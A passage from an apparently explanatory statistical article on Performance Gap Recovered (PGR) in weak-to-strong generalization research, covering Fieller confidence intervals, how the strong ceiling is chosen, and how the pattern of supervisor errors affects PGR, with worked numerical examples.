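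If the errors are normally distributed, the measured gap would fall within half a point of zero in about 12% of repetitions and would be negative in about 16%. The formula approximates PGR as a linear function of the gap, so it doesn't account for the sudden change of sign at zero or the extreme values on either side of it.

Gaps this small appear in published results. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes an experiment on GSM8K math problems in which Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. The supervisor scored 11.6% and the ceiling 12.6%. If the experiment used the standard test set of 1,319 problems, the gap is about 13 problems, and each additional problem the student solves raises PGR by almost 0.08. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.3 percentage points, larger than the gap itself.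 These scores alone therefore do not establish that the ceiling is better than the supervisor.

### Fieller intervals

Edgar Fieller developed the standard solution for ratios in papers between 1932 and 1954. His method tests every possible value of PGR and keeps those that the data don't rule out, instead of calculating PGR and adding an error bar. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the method as a series of hypothesis tests.

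Take a candidate value $r$. If the true PGR is $r$, then the true gain equals $r$ times the true gap, and the quantity

$$(\text{student} - \text{weak}) - r\,(\text{ceiling} - \text{weak})$$

should be zero apart from noise. It involves no division, so its standard error is easy to calculate, and it is approximately normal when the test set is large. The 95% confidence set contains every $r$ for which the quantity lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

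This procedure also shows when the set has limits. For very large values of $r$, the term with the gap outweighs everything else, and the test in effect asks whether the gap is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If it is, the test accepts arbitrarily large values of $r$, both positive and negative. The interval is therefore bounded only if the gap differs significantly from zero. von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, distinguish three cases, which look like this for PGR (the last two use 1,000 items, and all assume independent errors):

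- **Bounded.** In the image experiment, the gaps are about 10 and 28 times their standard errors. The Fieller intervals are 41% to 75% for ResNet-50 and 35% to 48% for ViT, almost the same as those from the variance formula.
- **Unbounded, with a range excluded.** Suppose the supervisor scores 69%, the student 75% and the ceiling 71%. The student clearly beats the supervisor, but the gap could be slightly positive or slightly negative. The set excludes values from about −1.65 to 1.03 and contains everything else.
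- **Completely unbounded.** With scores of 69%, 70% and 71%, neither the gain nor the gap differs significantly from zero. The set contains every number, so the experiment rules out no value of PGR.

The completely unbounded set is the correct result when the data carry almost no information about the ratio. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables*, proved for a class of related problems that no confidence interval can have both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length. According to von Luxburg and Franz, this means that a method for ratios that always produces bounded intervals can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level.

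An ordinary bootstrap has the same weakness because it takes its limits from a finite list of simulated PGRs. Dufour (1994) found that bootstrapping also fails to solve the problem in instrumental-variable regression, an econometric method whose simplest estimate is likewise a ratio. In 1995, J. T. Hwang proposed a variant that works. It bootstraps Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio and then solves for the limits as Fieller did, so it can produce unbounded sets. In simulations in *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), this variant performed as well as Fieller's method when samples were large enough.

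Franz also considers the simpler methods safe when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator. With accuracies near 70%, 1,000 items and independent errors, this requires a gap of at least 6 points. At a correlation of 0.5 between models, a little over 4 points is enough. Even with pairing and a correlation of 0.8, the 2-point gap in the example would only just be significant, and the Fieller interval would run from about −1.3 to 2.3.

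### The error bars in Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong

Most published error bars for PGR are simpler than this. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained Qwen-7B to judge whether answers to science exam questions were correct, using labels from five smaller models, first one at a time and then in combination. The paper reports the mean and standard deviation over three training runs with different seeds for each student, but only a single accuracy for each supervisor and for the ceiling.

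With Pythia-1.4B as supervisor, the student's accuracy was 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR 0.421 ± 0.042. The supervisor scored 0.685 and the ceiling 0.898, for a gap of 0.213. Dividing the spread in accuracy by the gap gives

$$\frac{0.009}{0.213} = 0.042$$

This matches the printed error bar, so the calculation treats the supervisor and ceiling as exact. The same division reproduces, to within rounding, eight of the ten error bars for single supervisors on this task. The other two, both with GPT2-Large as supervisor, are slightly smaller than the division gives.

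Franz calls this the "zero-variance" method because it assumes that the denominator has no error, and advises against it. In this experiment, the error bar shows only how much PGR varies when researchers retrain the student on the same labels and compare it with the same supervisor and ceiling on the same test questions.

The test set alone probably contributes more error than the variation between seeds. If its roughly 1,000 items are independent, the variance formula gives a standard error for a single run of 0.076 when the models' errors are independent, or 0.054 when their correlations are 0.5. Both exceed the printed 0.042. Simply adding the two kinds of error would count some of it twice, because some of the variation between seeds consists of random changes on individual items, which the standard error for the test set already includes.

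Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation between seeds. The printed figure is the standard deviation of single runs, and the standard error of their mean is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, at 0.024. But with only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side of the mean instead of 1.96. The mean PGR with Pythia is therefore 0.42 ± 0.10, and this interval doesn't include uncertainty from the test set, supervisor or ceiling.

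This error affects the paper's main comparison. With all five supervisors and the added confidence term, the new Bayesian method reached a PGR of 0.828 ± 0.038. FlyingSquid, an existing method for combining unreliable labels, reached 0.768 ± 0.035. The accuracies were 86.6% and 85.5%, a difference of about 1.1 points. Cui and colleagues note that their method was better with every seed, but all the seeds shared one test set, so this doesn't show that the lead would hold on other questions. For single runs, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.5 points if the two methods' errors are independent and 1.1 points if their correlation is 0.5. Averaging three runs would reduce it somewhat.

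The paper's second task had a smaller gap and a much larger error bar on PGR. The models extracted details such as restaurant names from requests to a home assistant, and were scored with a variant of F1 that gives partial credit for near matches. OPT-1.3B scored 0.665 as supervisor, and the ceiling was 0.748. The student reached 0.660 ± 0.059, for a PGR of −0.066 ± 0.715. This error bar was about 27 times as large as the 0.026 for the same supervisor on the science questions, because the student's score varied about 12 times as much between seeds and the gap was less than half as wide.

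### Averaging over seeds

When the supervisor and ceiling stay fixed, as in this experiment, computing PGR from the students' mean accuracy gives the same result as averaging their PGRs, but the two results can differ when each repetition has its own supervisor and ceiling. Suppose that in five repetitions the student gains 1 point each time, while the measured gaps are 3, 2, 4, 2.5 and 0.1 points. The PGRs are 0.33, 0.50, 0.25, 0.40 and 10, and their mean is 2.3. Averaging the accuracies first gives a mean gain of 1 point and a mean gap of 2.32 points, for a PGR of 0.43.

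More repetitions may not make the mean of the PGRs more reliable. If the denominator of a ratio follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no expected value, because denominators near zero produce extreme results too often. In the worst case, where the numerator and denominator are independent normal variables centered on zero, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution. The average of a thousand such ratios is no more reliable than a single one, as Franz explains.

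Measured accuracies are not exactly normally distributed. With 1,000 test items, the smallest nonzero gap is 0.1 percentage points, which limits how large PGR can get. But PGR is undefined for any repetition with a gap of exactly zero, and a few repetitions with tiny gaps can dominate the mean PGR. Averaging the accuracies across repetitions before computing PGR avoids most of these problems if the average gap is clearly different from zero.

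### Combining tasks

For separate tasks, there are at least three common-sense ways to combine the results: the median PGR, which Burns and colleagues used, the mean of the PGRs, and the ratio of summed gains to summed gaps. An invented case with three tasks and two training methods shows how they can disagree:

| | Gap | Gain, method X | PGR, method X | Gain, method Y | PGR, method Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
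| Task A | 30 points | 15 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Task B | 20 points | 8 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.35 |
| Task C | 2 points | 0 | 0.00 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Median PGR | | | 0.40 | | 0.35 |
| Mean PGR | | | 0.30 | | 0.48 |
| Summed gains / summed gaps | 52 points | 23 | 0.44 | 14.8 | 0.28 |

Method X has the higher median and summed ratio, while method Y has the higher mean. Y's mean is higher entirely because of its 1.8-point gain on task C. With 1,000 test items and accuracies near 70%, that gain is smaller than the standard error of the gap.

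The mean estimates the expected PGR on a task picked at random from the collection. It gives every task the same weight, including those whose PGR is mostly noise. The median describes a typical task and hardly changes with one outlier, which makes it a sensible choice for 22 datasets with different gaps. However, a method could fail completely on a third of the tasks without changing the median.

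The summed ratio estimates the share of the total available improvement that the students recovered. It equals an average of the PGRs weighted by the gaps:

$$\frac{\sum \text{gain}_i}{\sum \text{gap}_i} = \frac{\sum \text{gap}_i \cdot \text{PGR}_i}{\sum \text{gap}_i}$$

Tasks with tiny gaps therefore have little influence, and the result is stable as long as the total gap is large. But a few tasks with wide gaps can determine the result. The tasks also need a common unit, since adding points of accuracy to points of F1 has no clear meaning.

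None of the three generally equals the PGR calculated from median accuracies. Burns and colleagues plot median accuracy and median PGR in separate panels, and the median dataset may differ between them. Applying the formula to the three median accuracies in the first panel will not necessarily give the median PGR in the second.

The right error bar for a combined score depends on what the score is meant to describe. Resampling the items within each dataset is enough for a claim about these 22 datasets. A claim about language tasks in general also depends on which datasets the researchers chose, so the bootstrap should first draw datasets and then draw items within them. Burns and colleagues compare stopping rules using median PGRs across all datasets and supervisor-student pairs, with the standard error of the mean as error bars. Many of these results share a dataset or a model, so they are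 not independent. If the calculation counted each one as a separate observation, the error bars are probably too narrow.

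## How the strong ceiling is set and how it moves the score

The strong ceiling is the accuracy that one model reached in one training run. In PGR it stands for the most the model can do, but more labels, longer training or better settings would give a different number. The following table keeps the supervisor at 60% and the student at 70%, as in the first example, and changes only the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
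|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 points | 0.33 |
| 80% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| 72% | 12 points | 0.83 |
| 68% | 8 points | 1.25 |

The student performs equally well in every row. If researchers stop training the ceiling model too early or give it too few labels, the gap narrows and the student seems to have recovered a larger share of it. In the last row, the ceiling model scores below the student, so PGR exceeds 1, which also happens in published results.

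Readers who know the gap can convert a PGR from one ceiling to another:

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{new}} = \text{PGR}_{\text{old}} \cdot \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{old}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{new}}}$$

A ceiling that is 8 points too low raises PGR from 0.5 to 0.83 if the true gap is 20 points, but only to 0.63 if the gap is 40. This error matters most when comparing tasks or papers, because their ceiling models may have been trained very differently.

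### What one training run measures

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as everything the strong model knows, and the conference version of their paper compares it to "parametric knowledge", the information stored in a model's weights. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats the ceiling as the upper bound for students trained only on weak labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, calls the ceiling's error the "upper limit" and argues that a superhuman model might well be perfect given correct labels.

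The strong ceiling depends on how researchers elicit what the strong model knows. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues finetuned the whole model on correct labels and got an average accuracy of 82%, while a linear probe trained on the unchanged model with correct labels got 72%. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the student 70%, PGR would be 0.45 with the finetuned ceiling and 0.83 with the probe ceiling. When the researchers finetuned the model on weak labels before training a probe on correct ones, the probe's accuracy rose by 6 points to 78%.

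On some of the language datasets, accuracy after training on correct labels eventually fell as models grew. It seems more likely that the same training recipe brought out less of the larger models' ability, although a larger model from the same family could in principle be less capable at a task.

Results on the GSM8K math problems differ far more. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* reports a ceiling of 12.6% for Mistral-7B, but the same model scored 59.5% as a supervisor in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Their model may have scored higher because it learned to write out its reasoning, which helps greatly with such problems. Whatever the reason, the 12.6% ceiling is far below what Mistral-7B can do in math.

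*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) theoretically analyzes an extreme case in which the strong model starts from random weights instead of pretrained ones. In the paper's setting, such a model learns almost nothing about the target when the input has very many dimensions, even from correct labels. The weak supervisor's predictions stay correlated with the truth, so the "ceiling" is below the supervisor's performance.

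### Labels and training data

The most obvious choice in setting the ceiling is how many correct labels to train the strong model on. Using as many as the student gets from its supervisor isolates the effect of the supervisor's mistakes, but it also makes the ceiling depend on the size of the dataset. If more labels would still raise accuracy, the ceiling understates what the model could reach.

The difficulty of the training examples matters too. In a separate chess experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles and tested them on puzzles with Elo difficulty ratings of 2000 or higher. Finetuning left the models' performance on these hard puzzles about the same or slightly worse. A ceiling trained on easy examples could therefore be too low for a hard test, even if all its labels were correct.

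When the training and test data come from different sources, there are two reasonable ceilings. One trains on correct labels from the student's training domain, the other on correct labels from the test domain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the training domain, so a PGR of 1 there means that the student transfers to new data as well as a model trained on correct labels does. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, compares both. It splits the student's shortfall in the test domain into two parts:

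$$\underbrace{A_{\text{test-domain ceiling}} - A_{\text{training-domain ceiling}}}_{\text{cost of changing domain}} \;+\; \underbrace{A_{\text{training-domain ceiling}} - A_{\text{student}}}_{\text{cost of weak labels}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy in the test domain. Students trained with the ANCHOR method fell an average of 5.45 points short of the test-domain ceiling, but only 0.23 points short of the training-domain ceiling. The other 5.22 points come from the change of domain. If these students had beaten their supervisors by 3 points (an invented figure), PGR would be 0.36 with the test-domain ceiling and 0.93 with the training-domain ceiling. The lower value is relevant to someone who needs an accurate reward model in the new domain, and the higher value to someone who wants to know how much the weak labels hurt accuracy.

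### Settings and stopping rules

In the 2023 study, Burns and colleagues trained all models for two passes over the data on the language tasks, five on chess and one on reward modeling. They tuned their methods' settings on smaller models and 8 of the datasets, but they don't describe searching for the settings that would give the highest ceiling.

Trying more settings for the student than for the ceiling can raise PGR even if none of the settings is better. For example, researchers might try five settings for the student, keep the one with the best test score, and train the ceiling once. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will be about 1.16 points too high on average. This adds 0.06 to PGR when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is 20 points, and 0.23 when the gap is 5. Choosing the settings on separate validation data avoids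 this bias, but a student with well-chosen settings still has an advantage over a ceiling with default ones.

Stopping rules raise the same problem. The ceiling can use correct validation labels to decide when to stop, while a student on the language tasks has only weak ones. This difference is legitimate because the lack of correct labels is part of what PGR measures. But comparing the student's best test score during training with the ceiling's score at the end would unfairly favor the student. Burns and colleagues note that their best test accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations are noisy. A ceiling's final score is not raised in this way.

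### Noise in the ground truth

Errors in the ground truth affect the ceiling differently depending on where they occur. Consider a yes-or-no task in which a share $\eta$ of the test labels is wrong at random, independently of what the models answer. A model whose true accuracy is $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$\eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,a$$

Random label errors in a binary test set rescale accuracy linearly, so they leave PGR unchanged, apart from statistical error. If 20% of labels are wrong, true accuracies of 70% for the weak model, 75% for the weak-to-strong model and 90% for the strong ceiling become 62%, 65% and 74%, and PGR is 0.25 with either set of numbers. But the gap between the weak model and the ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, which makes PGR less precise. The strong model would also look mediocre at 74%, although it is right 90% of the time and even a perfect model would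 score only 80%.

Wrong labels in the training data can lower the ceiling, which raises PGR, but the weak supervisor is trained on the same kind of labels and may also get worse. The net effect on PGR depends on which model is more robust to label noise.

Human preference data, such as the raters' choices in the reward modeling experiment, adds systematic errors. If raters tend to favor longer replies regardless of quality, a ceiling trained on their choices learns the same bias and scores higher for it, because the test labels share that bias. A student that judged quality better than the raters would lose points where it disagreed with them. On such data, a PGR of 1 means that the student predicts the raters' choices as well as the ceiling does, not that it has learned which replies are good. Having several people rate the same pairs would show roughly how much of the ceiling's error comes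 from inconsistent labels, but it would not reveal biases that all the raters share.

### Matching extra training

Many methods give the student an extra training step. If this step would also help a model trained on correct labels, comparing the student with a ceiling trained without it overstates how much of the gap the student recovered.

In their reward modeling experiment, Burns and colleagues suspected that comparing chatbot replies doesn't come naturally to a model that has only been pretrained. Before training the student on weak labels, they therefore trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without using the raters' preferences. The text included the replies that raters liked least, so this step should not have revealed any preferences. However, some of the replies may have come from humans or stronger models, and the student could have learned from those.

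The same step also improved models trained on the raters' actual choices, so the researchers applied it to the ceiling model as well. Even against this higher ceiling, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR reached about 30% to 40% when they also used the correct labels to choose when to stop training, which they do not count as a valid method.

A matched ceiling is still not a complete control. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 0.1. If the extra step simply makes any strong model 2 points better, the student reaches 63% and the ceiling 72%:

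$$\frac{63 - 60}{72 - 60} = 0.25$$

PGR rises from 0.1 to 0.25 because the extra step improves the student and the strong ceiling equally but is not applied to the supervisor. The student is still as far below its ceiling as before. PGR would be 0.3 with the old ceiling, so giving the ceiling the same step as the student removes only part of the increase. If the supervisor had improved by the same amount too, PGR would not have changed.

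Burns and colleagues also ran this version, giving the supervisors the extra step, and PGR again improved. This is better evidence that the step helped students use weak labels, since a uniform improvement across models can't explain the higher PGR, although the step could still have helped large models more than small ones.

Matching the ceiling's data to the student's can be harder than matching a training step. On chess puzzles, the researchers also trained students by bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical bootstrap), in which each model in a chain labels puzzles for the next larger one. The chain had three steps, each with 50,000 new puzzles, and improved PGR, especially for larger students. A ceiling trained on 50,000 puzzles matches the last step but not the 150,000 puzzles used in the whole chain. The appropriate ceiling depends on whether unlabeled puzzles are scarce in the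 situation the experiment represents.

### The untrained strong model

None of the three numbers in PGR measures what the strong model could do before training on weak labels. One way to measure this is zero-shot prompting, which gives the model the task without any task-specific training or examples.

Chess is a good test because GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to it, in the same notation as those games, so a model could answer zero-shot by continuing the list. Larger models gave better zero-shot answers. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some strong students solve fewer puzzles than the same model did zero-shot.

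PGR can be positive even when training on weak labels makes the strong model worse. For example, if the supervisor's accuracy is 20%, the student's is 30% and the ceiling is 70%, PGR is 0.2. But if the strong model scored 45% before this training, the weak labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and a user would do better to discard them. A positive PGR shows only that the student beat the supervisor, which a much larger model may have been able to do before training on the weak labels.

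On seven language tasks, zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes and improved sharply for the largest models. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to finetuning on many tasks. Part of their high PGR may therefore reflect abilities that any method could easily bring out. Weak labels were still useful, since finetuning on them with the confidence term generally did better than prompting with five weakly labeled examples.

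### Knowledge that the ceiling lacks

Poor training or too few labels can make the ceiling too low. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that even a properly trained ceiling need not be an upper bound. The small supervisor can have knowledge that the large student lacks. If the student learns this from the supervisor's labels and keeps its own knowledge, it could outperform the same model trained on correct labels.

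The experiment paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study. This makes 180 combinations. The setup follows EleutherAI's replication, with up to 10,000 training examples per task split at random into halves. The supervisor and the ceiling both trained on correct labels for the first half, and the student on the supervisor's labels for the second, with the confidence term. Average accuracies were:

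| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
| Usual ceiling | 86.3% |
| Proposed ceiling | 89.2% |

The proposed ceiling counts a test item as correct if the supervisor, the usual ceiling model or both answer it correctly. The PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the proposed one.

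To find out where the student's correct answers come from, Goel and colleagues divided the test items into four groups. The accuracies above also determine the average size of each group:

| Supervisor | Usual ceiling | Share of test items | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% |

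When only the ceiling model is right, the paper attributes students' correct answers to elicitation, meaning the weak labels brought out knowledge the strong model already had. When only the supervisor is right, it attributes them to complementary knowledge passed from supervisor to student. On the second half of the training data, whose weak labels the students had seen, the corresponding accuracies were 56% for elicitation and 59% for complementary knowledge. Students thus learned much of what only the supervisor knew but applied less of it to new questions.

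Complementary items have a small effect on overall accuracy. They make up 2.9% of the test, and the student gets 42.2% of them right, which contributes roughly 1.2 points, compared with about 7 points from elicited answers. Averaged over model pairs, the student also scored below the usual ceiling on all 15 datasets.

Some of the 42.2% may also be due to chance. Goel and colleagues found that training on a different random half of the data changes about 11% of a model's predictions. They use this figure to explain the student's 12% accuracy on items that both other models get wrong, and conclude that 42.2% is well above chance. But 11% is an average over all items, and predictions change much more often on items that a model gets wrong. The ceiling model is wrong on 13.7% of items. If retraining changes 11% of its yes-or-no answers without changing its accuracy, half of the changes must be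 corrections. Those corrections, 5.5% of all items, would fix 40% of its mistakes without any help from a supervisor. If retraining changes only 5% of its answers, it would still fix 18% of its mistakes. The corrections are probably mostly on easier items, which the supervisor is more likely to get right.

The proposed ceiling has a related weakness, because combining the correct answers of any two imperfect models gives a higher score than either model alone, unless one model gets right everything the other does. At a change rate of 11%, combining two copies of the ceiling model would add 5.5 points, more than the 2.9 that the supervisor adds. The proposed ceiling is an upper limit on what choosing between the two models' answers could achieve. Reaching it would require knowing which model to trust on each question, and no one has shown a training method that reaches it.

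Three results would count against the argument:

- **Retrained ceilings do as well.** Researchers could train several more ceiling models on correct labels for the second half and test them on items that only the supervisor got right. If they also answer about 42% correctly, the student's success on these items needs no knowledge from the supervisor.
- **A better ceiling closes the difference.** The ceiling models trained on at most about 5,000 labels, with a low-cost method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If more labels or full finetuning made the complementary items disappear, the strong model would have had the knowledge all along.
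- **The choice of supervisor makes no difference.** A supervisor with the same overall accuracy but wrong answers on these particular items should produce a student that does worse on them. If it doesn't, the knowledge didn't come from the labels.

Goel and colleagues also measured how often the supervisor and the initial strong model agree, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracies. Students improved more on tasks where the two models were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85. This is consistent with students learning from differences between the models, but the correlation weakens to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. They also excluded three weaker supervisors because some students trained by them got worse, so the results apply to supervisors that already outperform the initial strong model on average. Much weaker supervisors, which are closer to the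 original motivation for PGR, may have less to add.

Other results also support the point that the ceiling need not be an upper bound. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) proved in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* that, for a type of linear regression, training on a weak model's labels can beat training on the same amount of data with correct labels. A suitable weak model leaves out input features that carry little information, which can reduce the student's error, though it doesn't improve the rate at which error falls with more data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, students trained with ANCHOR scored on average 0.11 points above the ceiling when tested in their training domain. A difference this small could easily be noise, but it puts PGR slightly above 1.

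### Reporting a ceiling

Readers can judge a ceiling only if they know how it came about. A useful report gives the accuracies of all three models and the following details:

- **Labels.** How many correct labels the ceiling had, where they came from, and whether they covered the same examples as the student's weak labels. For human judgments, this includes how often raters agree.
- **Training.** The number of passes, the stopping rule, and how many settings the researchers tried for the ceiling and for the student.
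- **Extra steps.** Any training that the student had in addition to the weak labels, and whether the ceiling and supervisor had it too.
- **The untrained model.** Its zero-shot accuracy on the same test, so that readers can see whether the weak labels helped at all.

The gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling also depends on the test set. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a ceiling of 19.6% on 500 math problems and 20.1% on a larger set of about 5,000. The supervisor scored 11.4% on the smaller set and 9.3% on the larger one, so the gap grew from 8.2 to 10.8 points even though the ceiling hardly changed.

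The most informative addition is a second ceiling measured with more training. If doubling the number of correct labels raises the ceiling from 80% to 84%, the PGR in the first example falls from 0.50 to 0.42, and researchers can report both values. If the ceiling stays at 80%, a shortage of labels probably isn't limiting it, though poor settings or noisy labels still could be.

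## Experiments that change PGR while the supervisor's accuracy stays fixed

If the supervisor and the ceiling keep the same accuracy, PGR depends only on the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues showed in the appendices of their 2023 study that PGR can still vary between sets of labels that are equally accurate. It depends on which items the supervisor gets wrong, how easily the student can copy those errors, and when training stops.

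On a yes-or-no task, the student's gain is the share of test items on which it corrects the supervisor, minus the share on which it makes a new mistake:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{corrected mistakes} - \text{new mistakes}}{\text{gap}}$$

Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that corrects the supervisor on 15% of the items and makes new mistakes on 5% has a PGR of 0.5. If it corrects only 5% and still makes new mistakes on 5%, its PGR is 0, even though the supervisor's labels are just as accurate as before.

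### Different errors at the same error rate

In the first experiment, the researchers began with correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match the error rate of a particular weak model. They chose the items to flip in five ways:

- at random
- the items with the longest prompts
- the items with the shortest prompts
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the items that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

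Burns and colleagues compared these with the weak model's own labels, with and without the confidence term. A bar chart shows the results for three of the language datasets on an axis from −100% to 100%, without printed values. They write that generalization can "vary wildly" with the structure of the errors, and that students generalize well when the errors are random noise.

The student learns something different from each pattern of errors. "Give the opposite answer if the prompt is long" is a simple rule, and a student that learns it repeats the supervisor's mistakes on new items. Errors on the items that are easiest for the ceiling model are more harmful in principle, because the clearest examples are all mislabeled. A student that generalizes from these labels to other items could end up less accurate than its supervisor. Errors on items where the ceiling model has low confidence resemble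 those of a supervisor who fails on hard questions, which is probably closer to how people fail.

Students also learned the longest-prompt errors much faster than a real weak model's errors, while students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training. The ranking of error patterns by PGR can therefore depend on when training stops.

A simpler experiment controlled how well the student could copy its supervisor. The supervisors and the student were linear probes trained on the internal features that a mid-sized GPT-4-family model computes for science questions (the SciQ dataset). Each supervisor used only some of the features, such as the first 300, and the student used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

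The students barely improved on these supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. The study reports accuracy, not PGR, but with the same floor and ceiling, a more accurate student always has a higher PGR.

### Why random errors average out

Suppose a student sees 25 similar items with the same correct answer, and each label independently has a 70% chance of being right. The majority of the 25 labels is then right about 98% of the time. A student that learns the most common answer for such items will be far more accurate than the labels, even if all it knew about the subject beforehand was which items are alike. If a misconception makes the supervisor wrong about the whole group, all 25 labels are wrong, and adding more would only reinforce the mistake.

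Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, estimate how much random errors cost. If a share $\eta$ of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random and the classes are balanced, one weak label is worth about

$$\lambda = 1 - H(\eta), \qquad H(\eta) = -\eta \log_2 \eta - (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

correct labels. At 70% accuracy, $\lambda$ is 0.12, so the 13,000 labels in the SciQ experiment would be worth about 1,500 correct ones. At 57.6%, the lowest accuracy in that experiment, they would be worth only about 220. A high PGR from random errors therefore requires enough data, and PGR should rise further as the dataset grows.

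Human errors are correlated because people share misconceptions and make the same mistake on similar questions. This is why Burns and colleagues call random noise "very disanalogous" to the case they care about. But human labels also contain slips of attention, which a student can average out.

A third version of the SciQ experiment shows what happens with both kinds of error. The researchers added random noise to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, and the student recovered to roughly that supervisor's accuracy. It removed the noise and kept the systematic errors. This can produce a misleading PGR. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate and the ceiling 88%. Flipping 10% of the supervisor's labels at random lowers their accuracy to 74%. If the student gets back to 80%, then

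$$\text{PGR} = \frac{80 - 74}{88 - 74} = 0.43$$

PGR would be 0 if measured against the original supervisor. A positive PGR with inconsistent human raters could likewise mean only that the student averaged out their errors. When Burns and colleagues deliberately added noise to ordinary weak labels, students copied the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but their final performance did not improve.

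### Later comparisons with random errors

Two later studies also compared systematic errors with random ones, although neither reports PGR. Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, to label images without any training on the task. They trained small image classifiers on a mixture of these labels and expert labels, then repeated the training with random errors at the same rate in place of BiomedCLIP's. AUC was 0.09 to 0.11 lower with BiomedCLIP's errors than with random ones on tissue images (PCAM), and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on skin images (ISIC 2019). If the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling were 0.2 apart in AUC, a difference of 0.1 would change PGR by 0.5.

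On chest X-rays the result reversed, and BiomedCLIP's labels led to an AUC 0.03 to 0.04 higher than labels with random errors did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how they made the labels. BiomedCLIP classified each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, and they applied this classification to all 15 diagnostic labels. Since the labels are related, a coarse classification still carries information about each of them, which random flips destroy. Systematic errors are thus not always worse than random ones at the same rate. The students in this study were smaller than the model that labeled their data, so the study supports the point about error patterns but is not a weak-to-strong experiment.

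*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) covers models that learn addition from their own answers to progressively longer problems. In one test, the researchers trained such a model on 19-digit problems and replaced some correct answers with random numbers of the same length. The model still performed well with up to 80% random answers. Random 19-digit numbers almost never coincide, so the right answer remains the most consistent one. This tolerance would not carry over to yes-or-no tasks, where flipping half the labels leaves no information. The model's own mistakes did more harm than random answers at a similar accuracy, which agrees with the 2023 results.

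### Writing the weak label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although a larger model should be able to fit any set of labels more easily. This bears on the worry from the first section that future models may copy human errors more readily than these students copied their supervisors' errors.

To test an extreme case, they made copying trivial. They added a sentence to every prompt with the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now match the weak labels by repeating the verdict, and since the test prompts contained it too, this also worked on new questions. The mean PGR across tasks almost disappeared:

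| Training method | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The supervisor's labels were no less accurate than before, and the student had the same pretrained knowledge. PGR on the original tasks therefore depends partly on how hard it is for the student to predict its supervisor. This limits what we can conclude about human supervision from a high PGR with a small model as supervisor.

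The confidence term still produced some generalization on several tasks, but the average of 0.046 is weak evidence of a benefit. If ±0.108 is the standard deviation across the nine tasks in the chart, the standard error of the mean is about 0.036, so the average is only 1.3 standard errors above zero.

The experiment does not show how PGR falls between these extremes. People's verdicts would not normally be in the prompt, so a model would have to infer them, and its inferences might be accurate on some questions and poor on others. The added sentence may also have affected students in ways other than revealing the label. Researchers could check this by adding the same sentence with a random verdict.

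### The limit of unlimited data

Even without a hint in the prompt, a student with enough examples could learn to predict its supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that a student simply trained to fit the weak labels, with infinite training data, would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of 0.

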